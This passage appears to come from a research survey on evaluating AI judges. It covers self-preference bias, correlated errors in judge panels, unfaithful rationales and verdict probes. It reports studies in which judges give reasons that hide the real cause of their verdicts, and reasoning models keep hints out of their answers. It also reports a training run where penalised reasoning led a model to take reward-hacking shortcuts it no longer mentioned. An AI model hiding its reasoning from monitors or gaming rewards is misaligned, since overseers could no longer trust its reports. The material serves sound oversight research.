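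The rejections are still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are ill founded, compared with one of the 39 it approves. Suppose the agent reports its conclusions to other people, gaining a point for each right one and losing a point for each wrong one. It can also have any conclusion fully verified first, losing 0.2 points for each one it has verified. Verifying the 101 rejected conclusions and reporting only the right ones raises their score from 13 to 36.8. Doing the same with the 39 approved conclusions lowers their score from 37 to 30.2. The agent should therefore keep the rejected conclusions for now but have them checked before it reports them.

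Agolli calls the resulting principle Comparative Authority. A negative self-assessment gives an agent a reason to examine its conclusion, but the agent should have to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so improves its choices in cases where the assessment and the conclusion conflict. The assessment may have more authority over the agent's actions than over its beliefs. Even an agent that is right to keep its conclusion may have good reason to delay an irreversible step.

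### Training for agreement

Agolli argues that a developer can't necessarily avoid the choice by training an agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agree, because that training can make either one worse. The agent could learn to give up sound conclusions, or to approve whatever it concludes.

How often agents conflict with their self-assessments isn't enough to guide the repair. In two hypothetical groups of agents, the self-assessment rejects every conclusion, its warnings are right 900 times in 1,000, and the agents keep 140 conclusions anyway. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so the agents score +50, and giving the self-assessment a veto would lower the score to 0. In the second, only 45 are sound, so the agents score −50, and a veto would raise the score to 0. The rate of conflict is the same in both groups, so to tell them apart a developer has to find out which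 of the disputed conclusions were sound.

The better way to fix the agent in the main example is to give its self-assessment access to the signal, or to a measured record of how often the conclusions the agent keeps are sound. The self-assessment would then be favorable for the 101 disputed conclusions, since 56% of them are sound. But it should also keep its own checks, because if it only repeated the agent's choices, it would no longer show which conclusions need verifying.

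### Whether any real model has such a signal

Agolli concedes that no one has shown that any current system works like the agent in the example. Existing studies measure whether models' answers are correct, but the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, and Agolli knows of no study that has measured one. Correctness and soundness can differ, since bad reasoning sometimes reaches a true conclusion and good reasoning from false information can reach a false one.

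No one has shown, either, that such a signal guides what a model keeps after a credible warning but is unavailable to its self-assessment. The closest evidence comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who found that the probability Gemma 3 12B gave to the words of its answer predicted whether it would change the answer after contrary advice. The model changed its answer easily when this probability was below a certain level, but abruptly became resistant above it. This shows that something inside the model governs its resistance, but it could be plain overconfidence. If the signal in the example were equally common in sound and unsound cases, the agent would keep 14 well-founded conclusions and 126 ill-founded ones, and score −112.

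Agolli's numbers, including the equal weights and the penalty for verification, are also assumptions. The example shows that the veto can do harm, not that it usually does. Lasonen-Aarnio's defence of yielding still applies to any model in which no developer has measured a useful signal.

Agolli proposes experiments that could supply the evidence. Researchers would collect investigations whose soundness they know, including some that reach true conclusions through bad reasoning and some that reach false conclusions through good reasoning. They would add accurate and misleading warnings, then look at the conclusions that the model's self-assessment rejects and measure how often a candidate signal accompanies sound and unsound reasoning. They would also strengthen or weaken the signal inside the model. If the signal works as the argument requires, this should change which conclusions the model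 keeps without changing its self-assessment.

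## Favouring one's own answers, and errors that models share

Developers often have a judge compare its own answers with another model's, for example when they rank several models on a benchmark. Judges tend to pick their own answers in such comparisons. This preference alone doesn't show bias, because the judge's answers may be better.

### What counts as self-preference

Self-preference is a tendency to favour one's own answers more than their quality warrants. To measure it, an evaluator needs another way to tell which answer is better, such as an answer key, a set of tests or human raters.

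Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the rate at which a judge picks its own answer minus the rate at which its own answer is in fact better. They call the latter rate the judge's accuracy. The bias then splits into two parts:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit

Unearned credit is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. Unrecognised merit is how often it picks the other answer when its own is better.

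Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 100 questions, and its own answer is better on 70 of them. It picks its own answer on 63 of those 70 questions and on 12 of the other 30. Unearned credit is 12/30 = 0.40 and unrecognised merit is 7/70 = 0.10, so

bias = 0.30 × 0.40 − 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05

The judge picked its own answer in 75 of 100 comparisons, and its answer deserved to win in 70 of them, so the bias is 5 percentage points. Comparing the 75% with an even split would overstate the bias as 25 points.

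The two parts can also cancel out. If the judge had picked its own answer on only 58 of the 70 questions, the bias would be zero, even though it would still have preferred 12 of its own answers that were worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on unearned credit.

However, a judge can have high unearned credit without favouring anyone. A judge that flips a coin picks its own answer half the time when that answer is worse, so its unearned credit is 0.50. If its own answer is better on 30% of questions, the formula gives a bias of 0.70 × 0.50 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.20. A researcher therefore has to rule out bad judgement before concluding that a judge favours itself.

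### Does a judge recognise its own writing?

An early explanation of self-preference was that judges recognise their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model pairs of summaries, one of which it had written, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which was its own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples. Among the trained versions, those that recognised their own summaries more accurately also favoured them more strongly.

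The experiment had no independent ratings of the summaries. Its evidence of bias came from having two models judge the same pair. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being the better one, and GPT-3.5 judges by the same standard, GPT-3.5 should give its own summary 30%. The models' actual figures added up to more than 100%, so each model rated its own summary higher than the other model did. But this could happen without either model recognising its own writing. A model that rates short summaries highly will probably write short ones, and will then prefer its own to a long one.

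Panickssery and colleagues also gave the judges the name of each summary's author, sometimes swapping the names. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. On the other, swapping the names made no clear difference. A more recent test, *The Quiet Bundling*, found no meaningful evidence that coding agents gave higher grades to code attributed to their own company.

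### How much of the preference is deserved

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all with known answers. To find out how often the models were right to prefer their own answers, the researchers looked at comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct. When the two best-performing models picked their own answers, they were right 97% and 95% of the time on maths problems, and 81% to 89% of the time on the other tasks.

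The same models judged badly when their own answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer, picked its own wrong answer over a correct one 86% of the time in maths and 73% on the multiple-choice questions.

These results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong when the two answers differ in correctness. Suppose a model has the correct answer in 96 of 100 such comparisons and always picks its own answer in those. If it also picks its own answer in 86% of the other four, it picks itself about 99.4 times, and 97% of those picks are deserved. But a judge that always picked itself without reading either answer would reach 96%. A high share of deserved picks therefore shows that a model answers questions well, but is almost no evidence of how well it judges.

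Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with a stricter control and found inconsistent results, and the Qwen models tended to favour themselves more.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues designed their control to separate this weakness from self-preference. It works as follows:

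1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and a comparison model answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders to offset position bias, and record the average probability it gives to its own.
3. Find another model that also answered the question wrongly.
4. Put that model's wrong answer in place of the judge's, keep the correct answer, and record the probability the judge gives to the wrong one.
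5. Subtract this probability from the one in step 2, and average the differences over all such questions.

The right answer to the question about Benjamin's books is $280. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer, $295, a probability of 54%, and another model's wrong answer, $260, a probability of 34%. Only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference, because the judge would have given the other 34 points to another model's wrong answer too. If several models got the question wrong, the researchers average over them. When a task has no answer key, they treat an answer as worse if a stronger or uninvolved model, or a panel of such models, preferred the comparison answer.

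They applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, though the result remained statistically significant in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and task. The average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge gives its own wrong answers less support than other models' wrong answers. Counting each of those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

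The table shows one model whose bias vanished on the maths problems and one whose bias remained.

| Judge | Probability given to its own wrong answers | Probability given to other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |

The result for Qwen is statistically significant but is based on only 20 wrong answers, because the model made few mistakes. Its 54.1% isn't directly comparable with the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported, since the two studies score verdicts differently. Larger models generally kept more of their bias than smaller ones.

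The control can also change which models look most biased. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of unearned credit among 11 judges, but the largest difference once the researchers applied the control.

The effect reversed on news summaries, the material that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' weaker summaries. This undercuts the earlier evidence of self-preference, but doesn't show that the two models were biased against themselves. The other models' summaries only had to be worse than the comparison summary, and since they came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, they may still have been better than GPT-4's.

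Even where a difference remains, the judge may not be favouring its answer because it is its own. If it misread a question, its own wrong answer contains the same misreading and will look convincing, while another model's wrong answer may contain a mistake the judge can detect. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. Agreement on the final answer therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, but the judge may still prefer the reasoning or style it would have used.

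### Current models and human work

The models in those experiments are old, but newer ones also rank their own answers highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it.

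All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of only 0.97, but there was almost no room for a larger one, because the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average and Opus ranked them first almost every time.

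A small part of the average gap of 1.22 places arises automatically, because a judge that moves its own answer up the list pushes other models' answers down. It is an outside judge for those models, so the ranks they get from outside judges fall. If the judges otherwise agreed, this would account for about an eighth of the gap.

A judge's preference for its own answers can show up in its rankings but not in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges gave them, but it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competing ones. It must therefore have marked the other models' answers even more harshly. An evaluator who looked only at scores might have concluded that it was biased against itself.

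Names don't seem to cause the effect in this study. On a subset of 200 questions, the average gap was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. The gap also remained when the researchers removed the marking criteria from the prompt, which suggests the judges weren't just rewarding answers written to fit those criteria.

Ansari and colleagues compared different judges on the same answer. They didn't compare one judge's verdicts on different answers, as Roytburg and colleagues did, so their medical study doesn't show whether a judge would support another model's equally weak answer just as strongly. The study also has no independent standard of quality yet, because the doctors' review is incomplete. Some of the gap may come from legitimate differences over what makes a medical answer good, and in some cases the model that wrote the answer may be right and the other seven judges wrong.

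People set the standard when the research group Epoch AI tested six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch's tests of this kind use tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects.

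That finding shows an undeserved preference, but the preference may not be limited to the model's own work. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products, and between academic papers, on the basis of descriptions written by people or by language models. The models tended to choose the ones that a language model had described. Epoch could test this by replacing a model's report with an equally weak report from a different model. If the judge preferred the new report to the human one just as often, the problem would be a liking for machine-written work or a failure to see its flaws, and using a different model as judge would be unlikely to help.

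### Trying to remove the bias

Warning a judge about self-preference may not reduce it. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and used three other models to decide which summary was better. Adding a reminder about the bias to the prompt didn't change any of Llama's undeserved choices of its own summaries. When they instead added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to Llama's internal states, three of the four versions they tried changed 97% of these choices.

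The same three versions changed between 47% and 93% of the choices in which Llama had rightly preferred its own summary. A judge that always picked the other model's summary would correct every undeserved choice, so the 97% is not impressive by itself. Further training of the judge was more selective, changing 49% of the undeserved choices and 11% of the deserved ones.

### Panels of judges

A developer can let several judges vote instead of relying on one model to judge its own work. This helps less if the judges make the same mistakes.

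Suppose three judges are each wrong 15% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

The panel is therefore right 93.9% of the time, compared with 85% for a single judge. If all three judges make exactly the same errors, they never outvote one another's mistakes, so the panel is also right 85% of the time.

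Real panels fall between these extremes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, predict a panel's accuracy from the correlation between its members' errors, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Their formula gives these results for three judges that are each right 85% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
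|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% |
| 0.3 | 88.4% |
| 0.7 | 85.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% |

The panel loses more than half of the benefit at a correlation of 0.3, and at 0.7 the two extra judges add almost nothing.

Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for asking a different one, because a judge's errors tend to repeat. On LLMBar, the instruction-following test, Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between repeated runs of the same judge was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for models from the company MiniMax. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by about 8 percentage points, while the formula above was always within 2.

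One of their examples, the smallest Qwen3 model, gained little from voting, but this isn't evidence that its errors are correlated. The model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If errors are independent, voting helps only when each vote is right more than half the time, so three votes from this model would have lowered its accuracy to about 44%.

Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how far different models share their mistakes. They built on an earlier measure, in effect kappa with "right" and "wrong" as the labels, which shows how far beyond chance two models succeed and fail on the same questions. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes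 into account the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine judges then marked other models' answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. Models that were more similar to a judge got higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was deserved, because the judges tended to be capable and similar models were often capable too. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama got 51% of a multiple-choice version of the questions right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

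An AI judge can accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake itself, without recognising who wrote the answer or favouring anyone. A model judging its own answers is the extreme case, because the judge and the author are the same model.

### Choosing the panel

Many rankings leave out a judge's verdicts on its own answers, which can change the result. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with all eight judges' rankings included, but it would have come fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, without each judge's ranking of its own answers.

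Leaving out those verdicts doesn't remove the advantage a model may get from being judged by related models. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, although this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that can process images, compared models built on Qwen with one another. In nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a different model, the judge favoured the related model. An evaluator can reduce this effect by choosing judges from several families, as Ansari and colleagues recommend.

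Judges from different families can still share mistakes. Goel and colleagues report that models' errors have become more alike as the models have become more capable, so a panel of the best available judges may be less independent than a panel of weaker ones. This loss of independence can outweigh the better judges' advantage in skill. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors reach about 90% accuracy by majority vote, while three that are each right 85% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.7, reach 85.5%.

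An evaluator can test a panel by giving it answers known to be wrong and counting those that every judge passes, as in the Singapore study.

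## Whether the written reasons are the real reasons

A judge's rationale could expose a bias such as self-preference only if it gives the real reason for the verdict. A rationale that does this is called faithful. A rationale that readers find convincing is called plausible, and it may or may not be faithful. Suppose a judge prefers a story because a note in the prompt dates it to 2025, but writes only that the story has vivid imagery. That may be true, but the rationale isn't faithful because it leaves out the effect of the date.

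Reading a model's rationale can't reveal whether it gives the real reasons for the verdict, because a fluent model can usually find something good to write about either answer. An evaluator has to change one factor, such as a date in the prompt, and leave everything else alone. If the verdict changes, but doesn't change when the evaluator repeats the original prompt, the factor influenced it. The evaluator then checks whether the rationale mentions the factor.

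*CRoS* (2026) adds hints to questions that a model already answers correctly. Each hint points to a wrong answer, and the test counts only the cases in which the model switches to that answer. If the hints pointed to the right answer, the model might have reached that answer without them, and a rationale that left out the hint could be accurate.

### False labels on unchanged answers

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added false labels to each pair, for example dating one text to 2025 and the other to 1950, and then swapped the labels. Other labels concerned the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The judges picked the better text and gave a brief reason.

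The table shows some of the results. A positive shift means the judge favoured the newer text, the educated author or the Black author.

| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Education | 74 | 13% |
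| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

The paper's text defines the shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its tables define it as the difference in how often the judge picks the first text under the two arrangements. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the underlying figures for GPT-4o. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and as many as 86 could have.

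The result for Claude 3 Haiku is clear despite this ambiguity. At least 71 of its 100 verdicts on stories changed with the date labels, and none of its rationales mentioned a date.

Qwen's 57% is harder to interpret because the researchers counted mentions in all the rationales, not just those for verdicts that changed, so some mentions may come from verdicts that the date didn't affect. Qwen also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, although swapping the ethnicity labels produced almost no net shift. A rationale can therefore be unfaithful by citing a factor that made no difference, as well as by omitting one that did.

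Not every shift is a mistake. An explanation from 1950 might be out of date, so a judge could have a good reason to prefer a newer one, though a faithful rationale would then mention the date. This justification is weaker for stories. Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, but rationales mentioned the label only 2% of the time for stories, compared with 10% for factual answers.

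The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Removing the stated reasons

A researcher can also test a stated reason by changing the case so that the reason no longer applies. If a model rejects an 80-year-old patient for a clinical trial because the age limit is 75, the researcher can change the patient's age to 70 and ask again. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) ran this test on the reasons models gave for rejecting patients. GPT-5 reversed its decision in 59.5% of the valid cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0%. In the remaining cases, the models still rejected the patient even though their stated reasons no longer applied.

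Some of those patients may have been ineligible on other grounds that the model hadn't listed, and the language model that checked the edited records for contradictions may have made mistakes. But a doctor who relied on the rationale to learn why the patient was ineligible would have been misled in more than a third of cases. The study's own system, VERDICT, avoids this by calculating the decision from a formal list of conditions, so removing those conditions has to change the decision. Errors can still occur when the patient's record is turned into formal conditions.

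*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports a similar gap in legal reasoning about contracts. Models discussed the cited clause 70% to 100% of the time, but replacing it with a different clause changed their verdicts only 43% to 50% of the time. The ideal rate of change isn't necessarily 100%, because a correct verdict can stay the same under a different clause. Still, discussing a clause at length is poor evidence that a verdict depends on it.

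### Asking for evidence first

In the experiment with false labels, the prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the reason can't have influenced the choice. The reason may still accurately describe what caused the choice, as people sometimes do when they explain a decision afterwards. If the reasons come first, they become part of the text from which the model computes its verdict. They seem to affect the verdict, since *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they were made to give a verdict without an explanation.

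Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turned this into a remedy that they call Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting a passage to support each note. It gives no verdict yet.
2. It scores both summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer change.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

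The researchers tested an evidence-first prompt on five small open models. In most of the experiments, the judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, written by the same model, with one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. After the judge gave its verdict, the researchers told it that the labels should have been the other way round. The judges then changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time with an ordinary prompt, compared with 5% to 22% of the time with the evidence-first prompt.

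Much of this improvement may come from ties. Without labels, the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie when they had to give evidence first, and almost none with the ordinary prompt. A tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases, but a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on this test because its verdict would never change. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method works when one summary is better than the other.

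Tapwal and colleagues also never asked the judges to reconsider without giving them new labels. Models sometimes abandon an answer just because a user questions it, so the labels may not explain all of the 76% to 85%. The study includes no confidence intervals.

An evaluator can delete an irrelevant label from the prompt but can't remove an answer's length, which makes another of their experiments more useful. They padded one summary with redundant text, and verdicts moved towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and by at most 2 with the evidence-first prompt. When the prompt merely told judges to consider the four criteria, the shift was larger, at 9 to 14 points, perhaps because naming the criteria gave judges more ways to justify preferring the longer text.

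### Reasoning models

Reasoning models produce both the long reasoning they write before answering and a shorter explanation for the user, and the two texts can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that misleading hints had influenced:

| Where the hint appears | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
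| Neither | 11.8% |

*Lie to Me* (2026) found much the same in 12 models, which mentioned the hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning and 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 12, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Someone who sees only the final explanation may therefore miss most of what the reasoning shows.

These figures come from keyword searches, which overstate how open the reasoning is. A model that writes "the professor suggests B" and then argues for B as if on the merits has mentioned the hint without disclosing that it followed it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, set a stricter standard. They gave 15 open models questions along with information about the user's views, and checked whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to those views. One question was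 about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The measure that matters most for oversight is how often an answer follows the user's preference without such a statement:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the intention)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the intention, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

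All 15 models stated the intention less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them state it more often.

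In some of the unstated cases, the model may have reached the same side as the preference independently, since each preference had only two sides and answers followed it between 43% and 58% of the time. The result is still a warning for developers whose judges collect their own evidence, because those judges get much of their information through tools.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. The researchers added a false note to the prompt saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's original verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly but still failed the agent.

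The researchers had another model compare the judges' behaviour with and without the note. It attributed 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes, and 75% of Claude Opus's, to excessive trust. In these cases, the judge investigated, wrote down the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. The rest involved invented evidence or too little investigation. An expert's opinion is normally worth something, but it shouldn't outweigh a direct count of the rows. Unlike the rationales about stories, the records of excessive trust contain the correct finding, so a person who reads the whole investigation can see that the verdict contradicts that finding.

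### Does a justification have to list every cause?

A short justification can't include everything that affected a verdict. A teacher explaining a mark doesn't need to mention that she could read the handwriting, even though she would have given a different mark if she couldn't. So a justification that leaves out a cause may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this idea by sampling many rationales for the same question. If a model leaves out a hint only because it has to be selective, some of the samples should mention the hint. They often did when the hint was attributed to a professor. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, although two other models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked by black squares.

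This supports the objection for some hints. If each rationale has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. But a user who sees only one rationale still has an 87% chance of not learning about the hint.

The objection is also weak when a verdict changes with a label. Suppose a judge prefers one story because it is "more vivid" than another, then prefers the other for the same reason after their labels are swapped. The stories haven't changed, so at least one of the rationales is false, not merely incomplete. In *The Silent Judge*, the judges always cited qualities of the text, such as clarity and completeness, to justify their choices, and never cited the labels.

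A reasonable standard is that a rationale may omit a cause if knowing about it wouldn't change how much weight the reader gives the verdict. By this standard, a rationale may omit the teacher's ability to read the handwriting. It must mention the date on a story, because readers would have little reason to accept the verdict if they knew that a different date would have reversed it.

### People's reports of their own reasons

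People also give reasons that aren't the real ones. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

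It would be unfair to reject AI judges just because their stated reasons can differ from their real ones, since the same standard would rule out human judges. But sharing this flaw with humans doesn't make an AI judge's stated reasons trustworthy. People often don't rely on examiners' accounts of their own motives when fairness matters. Many universities, for example, remove students' names from exam papers because an examiner could sincerely say that a name made no difference and still be wrong.

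An AI judge is easier to test than a person in one respect. An examiner who sees the same essay twice with different names will probably remember it, whereas a fresh run of a model has no memory of the last one. Evaluators can repeat the test for hundreds of essays and many different factors. This testing is also more important for a model, because a developer may use one model for millions of verdicts, and a hidden bias would affect them all in the same direction. Users who can get the results of such tests have less need to know whether the model has any introspective access to its reasons.

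### Training models to give acceptable reasons

A developer who finds bad reasons in a model's writing might be tempted to penalise them in training. Google estimated the effect of training on written reasoning by analysing an existing run in which a model sometimes took shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that produced no released model, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of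 shortcuts stayed about level, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

The model may simply have written less about each shortcut, so the fall of 61% doesn't mean that it openly took 61% fewer. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

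A calculation shows why training can have this effect. Suppose a model earns one point for passing a test and loses 0.8 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Suppose also that an honest attempt passes 30% of the time and a shortcut always passes.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

The penalty makes a shortcut that the model mentions less rewarding than honest work, as intended, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns the highest reward. Training will therefore tend to favour unmentioned shortcuts if the model ever tries one.

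OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that including a monitor of the reasoning in the training reward can produce better-behaved agents when training pressure is low. Under enough pressure, as Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the models learned to hide their intent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, even though that penalty didn't target bad reasoning. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

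The same could happen to a judge. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its rationales for factual answers. If a developer penalised those mentions, the rationales would look fairer, but the verdicts might still depend on education. The developer would also lose a visible sign of the problem, and the judge would look more like Claude 3 Haiku, which hardly ever mentioned such labels.

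Rewarding a judge for mentioning labels has the opposite weakness, because the judge could learn to mention them whether or not they affected its verdict, as Qwen did with ethnicity. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly notes that changing a model's internal states to increase such mentions may only draw its attention to one particular hint, without making its reasoning more faithful in general.

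It is safer to train the verdict than the rationale. A developer can reward the judge for giving the same verdict when irrelevant labels are swapped and a different one when the answer's quality changes. If the reward ignores the rationale, the rationale remains useful as a check. Training on verdicts may still affect rationales indirectly, so the developer should repeat the swaps on the trained judge, including some with labels not used in training.

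## Reading a verdict from the model's internal states

A judge's rationale can leave out what decided the verdict, so researchers also look for causes in the numbers the model computes while reaching it. They train probes on those numbers, change the numbers while the model runs, or trace the connections that carry them to the verdict. Each successive method takes more work and supports a stronger conclusion.

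### Probes, swaps and circuits

A probe shows that information is present in a model's internal states. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in a state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a state has only two numbers and training has set the weights at 2 and −1. A state of (3, 1) scores 5 and a state of (1, 4) scores −2, so the probe labels the first answer correct and the second incorrect. Orgad and colleagues used probes to find signs of error, but a judge may not use everything that a probe can detect. For example, a probe could probably tell from a judge's states whether an essay is in French or English, even if the language doesn't affect the mark.

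Researchers test whether a verdict depends on some internal activity by changing that activity and checking whether the verdict changes. They can remove the activity, often by setting its values to zero, or replace it with activity from a run on another prompt. For example, they might run a judge on "5 + 8 = 13" and "5 + 8 = 16", then copy some of the activity from the run on the correct sum into the run on the wrong one. If the judge now accepts the wrong sum, the copied activity affects the verdict.

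*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) gives an example of removal in a model that plays Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt states the target, so the model can compare its working with that number. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from one place in the text to another. When the working reached the right answer, 33 of the model's 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target. Switching off heads of this kind could stop the model from checking its own answer.

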